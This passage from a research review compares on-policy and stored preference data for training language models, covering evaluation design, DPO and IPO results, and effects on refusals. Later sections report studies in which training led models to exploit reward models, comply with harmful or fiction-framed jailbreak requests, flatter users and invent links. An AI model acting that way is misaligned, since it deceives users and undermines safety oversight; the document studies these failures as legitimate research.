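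Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simpler version of this problem. Their small models always output the most likely token, so only the input was random, and they estimated how often a random input would produce a given token. They found the true probabilities, between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, by running about four billion inputs, then allowed each method only 65,536 model calls. Plain sampling nearly always gave an estimate of zero. Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that trigger the token, was the most accurate. Their alternative extrapolates from the model's activations by splitting each one into two uncorrelated parts and recombining parts from different inputs, which turns 65,536 activations into about four billion artificial ones. It was less accurate than importance sampling, but it can give an estimate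 even if no search finds a triggering input.

The ranking of methods depends on how heavily underestimates are penalised. Wu and Hilton used a loss of 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate, 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate, and infinity for an estimate of zero. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) replaced it with a loss that stays finite at zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates. When underestimates and overestimates were penalised roughly equally, their method did best on two of three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, Wu and Hilton's extrapolation could do best because it tended to overestimate. A developer should choose the penalty before seeing any results.

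### Designing a fair comparison

To test whether the student's own responses make better training data, a developer should change only the source of the responses. Both runs should use the same starting model, prompts, loss, number of pairs and labeller. Sun and colleagues kept the labeller the same by discarding UltraFeedback's original labels and using one preference model, PairRM, to label both the stored responses and the student's own.

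The two datasets can unintentionally end up with different prompts, because filtering removes prompts from the on-policy dataset when all their samples pass or all fail. The developer should remove the same prompts from the stored dataset. Response quality is harder to equalise, because a strong model's answers are usually better than the student's. Reporting the average reward of the chosen responses and the reward gap between chosen and rejected responses at least shows how much the datasets differ.

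Filtered SFT and DPO on stored pairs differ in both the loss and who wrote the responses, so separating the two effects takes four runs: SFT on the student's passing responses, SFT on the stored chosen responses, DPO on pairs from the student, and DPO on the stored pairs. Comparing runs with the same loss isolates the effect of who wrote the responses, and comparing runs that use responses from the same source isolates the effect of the loss. The four runs also show whether the effect of who wrote the responses depends on the loss, which two runs can't show.

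Students should be compared at checkpoints throughout training, not just at the end, because quality often rises with KL divergence and then falls as the student exploits flaws in its training signal. Tang and colleagues plotted quality against KL divergence in this way, estimating the divergence from 256 prompts. Their final judge was an 11-billion-parameter preference model that had labelled the stored pairs, while the online runs trained against a smaller model that had learned from those labels. If the same model had been used for both training and final judging, exploiting its flaws would also have raised the final score. They tried several learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths for the offline runs but only one setting for the online runs, so any bias from tuning would have favoured the offline runs.

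An on-policy run takes more compute than a run on the same number of existing pairs because the model must first generate its responses. Suppose a developer draws eight responses of 400 tokens per prompt and half the prompts give no usable pair. Collecting 10,000 pairs then takes 64 million generated tokens, while one pass of DPO trains on only 8 million. By a common rule of thumb, a forward pass takes about 2 operations per parameter per token and a backward pass about 4. Generation needs only forward passes, while DPO needs a forward and backward pass through the model and a forward pass through the reference model, for a total of about 8 operations. Under these assumptions, the on-policy run uses three times the compute of a run on existing pairs, before counting the judge. A developer with a large stored dataset could use the same compute to train on three times as many pairs. A comparison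 at equal compute is therefore worth reporting alongside one at equal numbers of pairs.

### Ranking stored responses and judging new ones

A developer can evaluate a student by having it write responses and judging them, or by checking whether it gives the better of two stored responses a higher probability. Researchers call the first kind of evaluation generative and the second discriminative. The results can disagree, because ranking two responses depends only on their relative probabilities. Suppose two students have these probabilities of answering a prompt:

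| Response | First student | Second student |
|---|---|---|
| Good answer, labelled chosen | 2% | 40% |
| Acceptable answer, labelled rejected | 1% | 45% |
| Bad answers that are not in the test | 97% | 15% |

The first student ranks the pair correctly but nearly always gives a bad answer. The second ranks it wrongly but gives a good or acceptable answer 85% of the time. DPO on stored pairs trains the student on almost exactly the ranking task, so it can raise the test score without improving the student's answers.

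Tang and colleagues observed this in practice. Their models trained offline ranked 60% to 70% of the stored pairs correctly, judged by how much training had changed each response's log-probability. The models trained online stayed at or below about 50%, yet wrote better responses. Even among the offline runs, ranking accuracy hardly predicted response quality. A likely reason for the online models' low accuracy is that their training pairs keep changing as the models do, so they get little training in ranking any fixed set.

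Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, gives a formal limit on the disagreement. Let $\ell(x,y)$ be a loss between 0 and $L$ that measures how badly a response violates some principle. Razeghi compares its average over the student's own responses with its average over responses from a fixed source $q$:

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\ell(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[\ell(x,y)]\,\Big|\le 2L\,\text{TV}(\pi_\theta,q)$$

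TV is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of responses. For a loss that is never negative, the bound also holds without the factor of 2. Even then, it is of little use for long responses, because the total variation distance between two different models is usually close to 1, and the bound then allows any difference. The second average does not depend on the student, so practical tests on stored responses have to add a ranking or scoring task.

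Ranking tests are useful for comparing checkpoints because they are fast and repeatable and need no judge at test time. They can also include responses that the student would almost never write. But they cannot measure how often the student asks a clarifying question, refuses a request, or praises a false proof, because those rates depend on the responses it generates. In a conversation, the student's earlier replies also influence its later ones, so the developer has to let it write all of its own replies, with the system prompt and sampling settings it will have when deployed.

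## Which data source gives better preference training

Papers that favour on-policy data often cite two sets of experiments from 2024. Both mainly tested the effect of how recently the student had written its training samples. Later experiments compared the student's samples with other models' responses, and their results are more mixed.

### The 2024 case for fresh samples

Tajwar and colleagues started with a toy problem in which a response was a string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and its reward was the average of its tokens' rewards. In one version, the student rarely produced the best tokens before training, and in another it already produced them often. The student repeatedly wrote a batch of responses and trained on the best ones. With the same total number of samples, small batches from a recently updated student gave better results than large ones. The advantage was considerable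 when the best tokens were rare at the start and much smaller when they were common.

Tajwar and colleagues then trained language models with rewards based on length. When the shortest responses were best, which the starting model rarely wrote, students trained on fresher samples learned faster. When the dataset's average length was best, freshness made almost no difference. In a third version, the shortest responses were again best, but they had truncated most of the responses in the preference data, so the reward model learned from text unlike the student's. Fresher samples helped even more there than in the first version.

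A starting model that rarely writes very short responses will produce only moderately short ones in its first batch. Training on those makes shorter responses more common, so the next batch contains some very short ones. If all the responses come from the starting model in one large batch, the model being trained never trains on very short ones. The same pattern appeared with a 1.4-billion-parameter model on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that uses a reward model in place of human judges.

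Samples did not have to come from the latest version of the model. PPO worked about as well with eight updates per sample as with one, probably because it ignores samples whose probability has changed too much. SFT on the best of N samples improved with two updates per sample but got worse with too many.

Training the model to make rejected responses less likely helped in the same situations as fresh samples. DPO on fixed pairs beat SFT on the chosen responses alone when the starting model rarely wrote the best responses, but the two did about equally well when it often wrote them. DPO on fresh samples did best in the harder cases, so a developer can gain from using both fresh samples and rejected responses.

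Tang and colleagues compared online and offline IPO on four datasets: summaries, helpful answers, harmless answers, and conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the models trained online generally wrote better responses. Their best scores were also higher on all four datasets, with the largest leads on summaries and helpful answers. Tang and colleagues then tested five possible explanations for the difference.

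| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The online run uses a wider range of responses | Save all its data, shuffle them and train offline | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The stored responses are too poor | Use pairs from a student that has finished online training | Only slightly better than the starting model |
| Offline students rank pairs badly | Compare ranking accuracy with the quality of written responses | Almost no relationship |
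| The loss on pairs is at fault | Run SFT on the better of two responses instead | The gap remained on two of three datasets |
| The students are too small | Train students with up to 11 billion parameters | The gap shrank slowly |

Replaying the saved batches in their original order reproduces the online run. Light shuffling did no harm, but heavy shuffling removed most of the benefit. The student seems to need to train on each response at about the time it would have written it.

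Good responses were not enough either. The model that had finished online training wrote much better responses than the starting model, but training a new model offline on pairs of those responses hardly helped. According to the usual theory, the new model should have ended up better than the one that wrote the data. Tang and colleagues suspect the theory fails here because it assumes that the data source can produce every possible response.

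Offline training worked better when the starting model had written at least one response in each pair. Pairing the starting model's responses with those an online student wrote after 800 updates gave better results than pairing the student's responses after 800 updates with its responses after 4,000.

The original stored pairs were also hard to beat because Tang and colleagues had run SFT on all the responses in them before comparing the methods. As a result, the starting model already wrote similar text. The gap between online and offline training therefore probably came mostly from generating new samples during training, and it is weak evidence about how well pairs from an unfamiliar model would work. Most of the models they trained were also small, with 770 million parameters.

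### Different tasks and different students

Li and Khashabi compared DPO on stored UltraFeedback pairs (off-policy) with DPO on responses the student had written before training (on-policy). They labeled both sets with the same reward model and split the AlpacaEval 2 prompts by task. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on-policy training gave a length-adjusted win rate 5.72 points higher than off-policy training on mathematics and 7.02 points higher on coding, but 2.85 points lower on creative writing and 3.29 points lower on personal recommendations.

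UltraFeedback's responses come from 17 models, so they probably show the student more ways to write a story or recommend a film than its own samples do. For a mathematics problem, variety matters less than getting the right answer. But the differences between tasks are uncertain. Li and Khashabi sorted AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts into 16 categories, or about 50 each. Even with 100 prompts, a win rate of 30% has a standard error of about 4.6 points. Testing both students on the same prompts reduces the noise, but the gaps of about three points could still be due to chance.

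Over all prompts, neither source had a clear advantage, and an equal mix beat both:

| Student and stored dataset | Before training | Stored pairs | Own samples | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT, UltraFeedback | 8.5% | 14.2% | 15.2% | 20.6% |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT, HelpSteer2 | 8.5% | 14.7% | 15.3% | 21.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 24.4% | 27.9% | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, HelpSteer2 | 24.4% | 24.8% | 25.1% | 29.1% |

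All the runs used the same number of pairs, so the mix's advantage did not come from having more data. The paper's headline figure, an average gain of 6.03 points over a single source, matches only the Tulu results. The average gain for Llama is 3.0 points.

Making the student's own samples more varied did not have the same effect. Li and Khashabi tried raising the temperature and asking Llama for a different answer each time, but both methods lowered the samples' average reward and the trained student's score. Filtering the stored half of the mix to the 40% of pairs with the highest total reward did help. Choosing stored pairs by reward usually worked better than choosing them by their probability under the student.

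The better source also depends on the model being trained. Sun and colleagues ran two rounds of DPO on each of three models, trying every order of stored UltraFeedback pairs and the model's own samples. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B after SFT | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.59% | 8.12% | 5.81% |
| Stored | 27.73% | 20.77% | 5.97% |
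| Own | 34.04% | 13.70% | 4.21% |
| Stored, then stored | 27.83% | 23.77% | 6.44% |
| Stored, then own | 40.57% | 33.28% | 4.92% |
| Own, then stored | 36.36% | 22.22% | 5.73% |
| Own, then own | 44.52% | 19.16% | 5.55% |

Llama always gained more from its own samples than from stored pairs, while Phi-2 always did better with stored pairs. In the first round, Zephyr gained more than twice as much from stored pairs as from its own samples. After that round, its own samples added 12.51 points, while more stored pairs added 3.00.

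Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. In the first, preference injection, the student rarely writes good responses, so comparing its own samples teaches it little about what a good response looks like. It benefits most from varied data at this stage. In the second, preference fine-tuning, the student writes good responses often enough to learn from them, and data quality matters more than variety.

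To separate these properties from authorship, they also trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3, which were better on average than the stored responses but less varied. In the first round, Llama-3's pairs gave Zephyr a length-adjusted win rate of 13.53%, almost the same as its own samples did and far below the 20.77% from stored pairs. After a first round on stored pairs, a second round on Llama-3's pairs gave 29.32%, compared with 23.77% for more stored pairs and 33.28% for Zephyr's own samples. Without the length adjustment, the second-round win rates were almost identical, at 37.0% for Llama-3's pairs and 36.9% for Zephyr's own. Off-model pairs can therefore act much like on-policy ones. The control supports the two-stage account, but it covers one student and two outside datasets, which may differ in more than quality and variety.

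#### A test for choosing the source

Sun and colleagues propose a test that requires no training. For each prompt, a preference model compares each of two responses from the student with each of two stored responses. If the student wins more than half of the comparisons, the next round should use its own samples; otherwise, it should use the stored pairs. Before training, Llama won 62% of its comparisons and Phi-2 won 23%. Zephyr won 40% before training and 66% after a round on stored pairs, which matches the training results: stored pairs worked better for it at first, and its own samples worked better after that round.

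The formal argument for the test starts from an ideal distribution $\pi_G$, defined so that differences in log-probability reproduce the labeller's preferences:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(\log\pi_G(y_1\mid x)-\log\pi_G(y_2\mid x)\big)$$

The better source is then the one whose probabilities rank responses more like $\pi_G$ does. The student and the source of the stored responses write very different texts, so each should give its own responses a higher probability than the other's. Counting how often the preference model prefers each one's responses therefore measures its agreement with $\pi_G$.

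With two more models included, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, the test picked the better source in 14 of 15 comparisons with DPO, although four of the differences were below one point. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own samples. Its samples beat the stored responses 58% of the time, but training on the stored pairs then raised its score by 8.52 points, compared with 5.46 for its own samples. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the low quality of Zephyr's samples, which won only 46% of the time after adjusting for length. Developers using the test should therefore also adjust for length.

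A larger failure occurred with SLiC-HF, another loss function for preference pairs. Llama won 66% of the comparisons after a round on stored pairs, but training on its own samples then cut its AlpacaEval score from 28.88% to 12.66%. The test also measures only quality. Llama's responses would almost certainly have beaten Zephyr's at the start, so Llama's pairs would have been the choice under the test, yet they did no better than Zephyr's own pairs. A short trial run with each source is a more reliable way to choose.

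### Better chosen responses or a clearer difference

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, found that the quality of the chosen response matters much more than that of the rejected one. They collected five responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model and trained Tulu-3-8B-SFT on different pairings. Before training, the model scored 12.7% on AlpacaEval 2. These are the results for UltraFeedback prompts:

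| Chosen response | Rejected response | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

Replacing the best chosen response with a low-quality one lowered the score by 10.7 points, while replacing the worst rejected response with a high-quality one lowered it by 2.9. In another test, widening only the gap in reward while keeping the chosen responses the same raised the score by just 0.8 to 1.4 points.

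These results suggest that selecting good responses can matter more than where they came from. Li and Khashabi used the same student and reward model but reached only 14.2% with UltraFeedback's stored pairs. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the untrained student scored 8.5% in their tests and Pan and colleagues added responses from Mistral models. But the difference between the figures is far larger than the one-point gap Li and Khashabi found between stored pairs and the student's own samples.

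On-policy data also helped when Pan and colleagues added a small amount to stored pairs. When the chosen responses in those pairs were good, a 10% on-policy share raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5% to 39.4%, and a 20% share did no better. When the chosen responses were poor, a 10% share raised the score only from 25.8% to 27.7%. Accuracy on GSM8K rose slightly in both cases, but with good chosen responses, the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by about two points.

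Fresh rejected responses by themselves seem to add little. Suppose the chosen responses come from a fixed dataset and the student writes new rejected ones throughout training. With a small $\beta$, the weight on every pair stays close to $\beta/2$, so the average DPO gradient is about

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{y_l\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right]\Big)$$

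The second average is zero because updates on a student's own unfiltered samples cancel out, which leaves the SFT gradient on the chosen responses. The next term in the approximation acts as a KL penalty. In experiments on UltraFeedback, this version of DPO scored 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for further SFT on the same chosen responses.

#### Delta learning

According to the delta learning hypothesis, which Scott Geng and colleagues proposed in 2025, even weak responses can improve a student if one response in each pair is clearly better than the other. With the Olmo 3 pairs described earlier, the developer can assume the 32-billion-parameter model's response is usually better than the much smaller model's, so the method needs neither samples from the student nor a judge.

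A formula from Pan and colleagues shows how this could work. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of chosen responses and $\pi_l$ that of rejected ones, drawn independently. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the student answers a question correctly 90% of the time, the model behind the chosen responses 80% and the model behind the rejected ones 60%. Correct answers are then 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 times as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, and wrong answers are half as common (0.2/0.4). With $\beta=1$, the student's odds of answering correctly rise from 9:1 to 24:1, which is 96% accuracy, even though both other models are worse than the student. SFT on the chosen responses would pull the student down towards 80%.

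The same formula amplifies every other difference between the two models. If the larger one uses more headings or writes longer answers, the student learns to do the same. With $\beta=0.1$, the exponent of 10 would in theory turn even a small difference in style into a strong tendency, though in practice training usually stops well before the loss reaches its minimum.

Pan and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect a student to become much better than the chosen responses, but their formula allows it. Their experiments do show that better chosen responses help more than a wider gap between chosen and rejected ones. Olmo 3 is evidence that a full training recipe can make good use of off-policy pairs, but it isn't a controlled comparison with on-policy pairs. Its chosen responses also came from a 32-billion-parameter model, which is not a weak source.

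#### Evidence against off-policy pairs

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, conclude that the student needs to train on its own samples. They trained EuroLLM-9B on 20,000 prompts in seven European languages, sampling 64 responses from it for each prompt and using a reward model to form preference pairs. They then repeated the training with responses from aya-3B, a smaller model. The table gives the average change in benchmark scores across the seven languages when the student was trained on all of them together.

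| Training method | EuroLLM's own responses | aya-3B's responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs | +0.4 points | +0.2 points |
| SFT on the highest-scoring response | 0.0 points | −6.8 points |

The difference for DPO is tiny, and it may not be due to which model wrote the responses. The model that wrote the off-policy responses has only a third as many parameters as EuroLLM. Zhang and colleagues also sampled from it at a temperature of 0.1 instead of 0.7, which makes the 64 responses more alike and the pairs less informative. The large loss appears under SFT, where the student imitates a weaker model's text. This fits the delta learning example, in which the same chosen responses help under DPO but hurt under SFT.

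They also tested whether drawing new samples during training helps. On Danish tasks, DPO on EuroLLM's stored samples gained about 0.6 points, while the online version stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score. They suspect that the online student learned to exploit the reward model. The test covered one language and drew only 16 responses per prompt, so it is much weaker evidence than Tang and colleagues' results on four datasets.

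### Coverage and repeated rounds

Theoretical work explains much of the advantage of on-policy data through coverage, which measures how well a data source includes the responses that an ideally trained student would write. If $\pi^*$ is that ideal policy and $\mu$ the distribution that supplies the data, a simple measure is

$$C=\max_y\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

A smaller $C$ means better coverage. If the ideal student would give a certain kind of response 20% of the time and the source gives it 0.02% of the time, $C$ is at least 1,000.

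With unlimited data, DPO would lead to the same student from any source that can produce every response. This is because, under the Bradley–Terry model, the DPO loss on a pair is smallest when $\beta$ times the difference in log-ratios equals the difference in rewards, no matter how often the pair appears. With limited data, coverage matters more because good responses that the source rarely produces may never appear. DPO can then make them more likely only through generalisation.

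Repeated on-policy sampling can improve coverage, as *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* argues. Suppose 0.1% of the student's responses are the kind the developer wants, and the developer needs 1,000 of them. Sampling only from the starting model takes a million responses. If the developer instead trains after every 100 examples, and each round triples the odds of a wanted response, the first round takes 100,000 responses, the second 33,400 and the third 11,200. The total for all ten rounds is about 151,000.

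Two thirds of those samples go into the first round. A developer who already has stored examples of the desired response can skip most of that sampling and switch to the student's own samples once enough of those are good. This order of training is a plausible explanation for Zephyr's jump to 33.28%. Llama-3's own responses were already better than the stored ones, so starting with the stored ones could improve it less.

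In the shuffling test of Tang and colleagues, the offline students trained on exactly the same responses as the online ones but still did worse under IPO, so coverage does not explain the whole difference. With SFT on the better of two responses, shuffled data worked about as well as online sampling. The order of the data seems to matter more for losses that lower the probability of rejected responses, perhaps because the student trains on many of these responses when it is no longer likely, or not yet likely, to produce them.

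#### How repeated rounds change the result

Repeated rounds can also change the policy that training leads to. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 60% of the time, and the student starts by giving each answer half the time. With $\beta=1$, an ideal DPO round would produce a student that gives A 60% of the time. Further rounds don't change this result if the developer refreshes the samples but keeps the original reference model.

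The result is different if the developer also replaces the reference with the latest student. Each round then applies the full reward again, so after $k$ rounds

$$\pi_k(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In the example, the odds of A grow by a factor of 1.5 each round. After ten rounds, the student gives A 98% of the time. Ten rounds with a moving reference have the same effect as one round with $\beta$ divided by ten. Repeated rounds can therefore also reduce variety by turning a mild preference among the judges into a near-certain response from the student.

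The source of the samples also matters when no single reward can explain people's preferences. Suppose the judges prefer style A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by 60% to 40%. This can happen when groups of people use different criteria. The minimiser of the IPO loss scores each response by how often it beats responses from the sampling distribution:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=c\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\left[P(y\succ y')-P(y'\succ y)\right]+\text{constant}$$

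Here $c$ is a positive number that sets how far the student moves. If 80% of the samples are in style B and 10% each in A and C, A gets the highest score. Once most samples are in style A, C gets the highest score, and later B does. With a moving reference, the student can keep cycling through the three styles. Stored pairs keep the ranking the same throughout training, but that ranking depends on which styles are common in the dataset.

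### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they compare different things. The 2024 experiments mainly tested whether refreshing the student's samples helps, and they are good evidence that it does when the best responses are initially rare. The chat results from Lanchantin and colleagues, described earlier, also suggest that refreshing helps. None of these results shows how well another model's responses would work.

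Stored responses may also be better or worse than the student's own. UltraFeedback's responses come from models ranging from GPT-4 to weak ones such as Alpaca-7B, all from 2023 or earlier. Sun and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct beat the stored responses in most comparisons, while Zephyr and Phi-2 usually lost to them. If a more recent student does better with on-policy data than with UltraFeedback, that may only mean the dataset is out of date. A more useful test would use stored pairs from current models, like those used for Olmo 3.

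How on-policy pairs are made may matter even more. Li and Khashabi, like Sun and colleagues, used UltraFeedback prompts, and the two teams started from closely related Llama models with almost the same AlpacaEval score. Stored pairs added 3.1 points for Sun and colleagues and 3.5 for Li and Khashabi, but the student's own samples added 9.5 points for Sun and colleagues and 2.9 for Li and Khashabi. Xiao and colleagues brought Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 49.1% with its own samples by choosing the pairs more carefully.

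Results from the student's own samples thus range from about 27% to 49% for similar students, a much wider spread than the gap between the two sources in either direct comparison. The studies used different reward models, numbers of samples and training settings. Li and Khashabi used one learning rate and one value of $\beta$ for all their runs, and they acknowledge that better settings might change the comparison. A developer who gets poor results from on-policy pairs should therefore check how the pairs were made before concluding that stored data are better.

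Most of these comparisons rely on AlpacaEval 2 and its judge model. Zephyr's average answer more than doubled in length after one round on stored pairs, and the length adjustment may not fully correct for the judge's bias toward longer answers. A higher win rate is also not evidence that the student refuses the right requests or corrects a user's false proof.

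## Effects on refusals, sycophancy and adherence to principles

Models trained on different preference pairs can score the same on general benchmarks but differ greatly in how often they help with harmful requests. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed this in *More is Less* with six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They ran SFT on each model with 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples, then ran DPO on pairs for the same 10,000 prompts, varying the source of the responses.

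With general prompts from UltraFeedback, changing the source of the training data shifted each model's average over five standard benchmarks by at most two percentage points. Wang and colleagues then repeated the comparison with prompts from SafeRLHF, a dataset of mostly harmful requests, and tested the models on 100 requests from AdvBench, such as one for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful). The table gives the percentage of responses that scored 5.

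| Chosen and rejected responses | Llama-2 | Llama-3.1 | Mistral v0.1 | Mistral v0.3 | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's best and worst, by reward model | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 |
| Best and worst from 11 models, by reward model | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 |
| Best and worst from the six students, by reward model | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 |
| Stored pairs with human labels | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 |
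| GPT-4o's response over the student's | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 |
| A larger model's response over the student's | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| Stored human-preferred response over the student's | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 |

The student's own pairs gave the lowest rate for every model, averaging 14%. Stored pairs, in which other models wrote both responses, averaged 26%. The worst results, about 55% on average, came from pairs in which the chosen response was always from another source and the rejected one was always from the student. Yan and colleagues saw something similar in mathematics, where their two runs with mixed authorship scored lowest.

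With only 100 requests, a difference such as 27% against 30% could easily be due to chance. But the student's own pairs gave the best results in all six models, and a second set of harmful prompts showed the same pattern. The lack of harmless requests is a more serious gap, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Wang and colleagues also report no results for the models before DPO, so it is unclear whether the mixed pairs made the models less safe or just failed to make them safer.

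The ranking also depends on the safety measure. Wang and colleagues also counted responses that contained no standard refusal phrase. Training on pairs from all 11 models gave the lowest or tied for lowest rate of such responses every time, averaging 36%, compared with 54% for the student's own pairs. GPT-4o's verdicts are probably more accurate, since a response can be harmless without a standard refusal phrase. Still, after Mistral v0.3 was trained on its own pairs, at least 65% of its responses neither used a standard refusal nor got the top harm score, and it is unclear what those responses contained.

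On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common falsehoods, the order was reversed. After training on UltraFeedback prompts, all six models scored 4 to 11 points higher when the chosen responses came from GPT-4o than when the models trained on their own pairs.

### Does style explain the difference?

Wang and colleagues think that pairs from different sources are too easy to tell apart. If GPT-4o wrote every chosen response, the student can lower its loss by learning to prefer GPT-4o's style, without learning anything about safety. They trained a linear classifier to predict whether a response was chosen or rejected. It separated GPT-4o's responses from the student's almost perfectly, but its scores for the student's own chosen and rejected responses overlapped. The DPO loss on the GPT-4o pairs fell to nearly zero within a few steps. The student would learn little from those pairs afterwards, because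 the weight on a DPO pair shrinks as its loss falls.

This evidence shows that an easy cue exists, but not that the cue is style. In an ideal safety dataset, where every chosen response refuses and every rejected one complies, a classifier could also separate the two easily and the loss would also fall fast. Attempts to find the cue failed. The harmful response rate was 51% for pairs with a human-preferred chosen response, 49% after matching average lengths, 60% after removing stray formatting, and 53% after keeping only pairs that were equally relevant to the prompt.

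A clear difference between the two responses can sometimes help. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on that model, describes an attempt to improve older preference data by having better models write the responses. The new data did not improve the model, probably because the chosen and rejected responses were both good. Pairs with a larger difference in quality did improve it. Wang and colleagues themselves found the lowest rates of harmful responses at a moderate level of separability, and suggest that pairs that are very hard to separate provide too weak a signal.

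Wrong labels could also explain some of the results. In the three worst methods, the outside response counted as better only because of its source. If the student refused a harmful request and the outside response complied, DPO trained the student to refuse less. Human-preferred responses can easily have this problem, because a person may have chosen the less harmful of two harmful answers. GPT-4o refuses most harmful requests, so wrong labels are a less likely explanation for its pairs. Relabeling the same mixed pairs with a reward model would help separate the two explanations. Wang and colleagues describe such runs but do not report their harmful response rates.

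Training on the student's own pairs can also make a model less safe. DPO on such pairs made two models refuse less often through the likelihood displacement described earlier.

### Stored pairs that reward compliance

Wrong labels weakened refusals in a widely used open model. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Goodfire, a company that develops tools for examining models' internals, compared OLMo 2 7B before and after DPO. Both versions refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the researchers added "no more than 50 words" to the request, the version before DPO still refused every time, but the version after DPO complied in 95% of samples. Harmful responses also rose sharply overall after DPO on 120 real user prompts that combined a harmful request with an instruction about format or tone.

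To find the cause, the researchers took 150 prompts on which only the DPO version complied. For each prompt, they subtracted the model's average internal activations on the refusal from those on the complying response, then averaged the differences across prompts to get one direction. They also subtracted the activations on the rejected response from those on the chosen response in each of the 378,000 training pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely the result matched that direction. In the top pairs, the chosen response complied with a request for explicit or insulting content and the rejected response refused. The researchers then changed the data and repeated DPO from the same starting model.

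| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with a response from four selected models | 84% |

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report for OLMo 2, describes preference data built from the responses of twenty models. GPT-4o graded the responses, and the developers used the highest-scoring one as the chosen response and a random other one as the rejected response. The models included GPT-4o, several Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models, and older models such as Falcon 7B. The developers also included samples from OLMo's own SFT checkpoints, so only part of the data came from other models.

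Swapping the labels is the most informative test because it left the texts and the models that wrote them unchanged. The harm must therefore have come largely from which response GPT-4o preferred. The evidence that particular models were responsible is weaker. Goodfire tried four ways of identifying the worst models, each of which picked a different set of four, and the 84% figure is the best of the four results. If all twenty models appeared equally often, removing four would also discard about 37% of the pairs, compared with 8% for removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs.

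Sampling only from the student would probably have avoided most of this problem, because a student that nearly always refuses such requests gives the judge few complying responses to choose from. But if the student did comply once, a judge with the same bias would choose that response, and repeated rounds of training could then make compliance more common.

Newer preference data have similar faults. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) found in *Anatomy of Post-Training* that DPO on Dolci, the preference data behind Olmo 3, makes models less robust to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. Many of the preference pairs responsible for this present a harmful request as fiction. In an example from Goodfire's summary of the work, *Predictive Data Debugging*, a user asks how a character in a thriller would illegally modify a handgun. The model refused before DPO and tried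 to help afterwards. Ai2 (2026), which develops Olmo, attributes part of the decline to the pairs that reward compliance.

Average scores can hide such changes. DPO on Dolci had little overall effect on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. But the trained model praised users who sent it profound-sounding nonsense about physics, whereas the original model had replied neutrally. It also gave many more links on sensitive topics, nearly all of them invented. The researchers could only partly undo these two effects by changing the data or training. Goodfire sells software based on this method, so it has a commercial interest in such findings.

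### Refusals in the student's own words

Recent work on reasoning models compares the two sources of data under SFT. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) used prompt distillation, in which the student answered harmful prompts with an added instruction that the prompt was harmful and that it should refuse. A guard model removed unsafe responses. The student answered harmless prompts without the instruction.

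Lee and colleagues prove when these data are closer to the student than a teacher's filtered responses. Let $\lambda$ be the share of harmful prompts. Let $G_b$ and $G_h$ be the average KL divergence from the teacher's passing responses to the student's own passing responses, on harmless and harmful prompts respectively. Let $H$ be the average divergence that the refusal instruction introduces. The teacher's data are then further from the student by

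$$(1-\lambda)\,G_b+\lambda\,(G_h-H)$$

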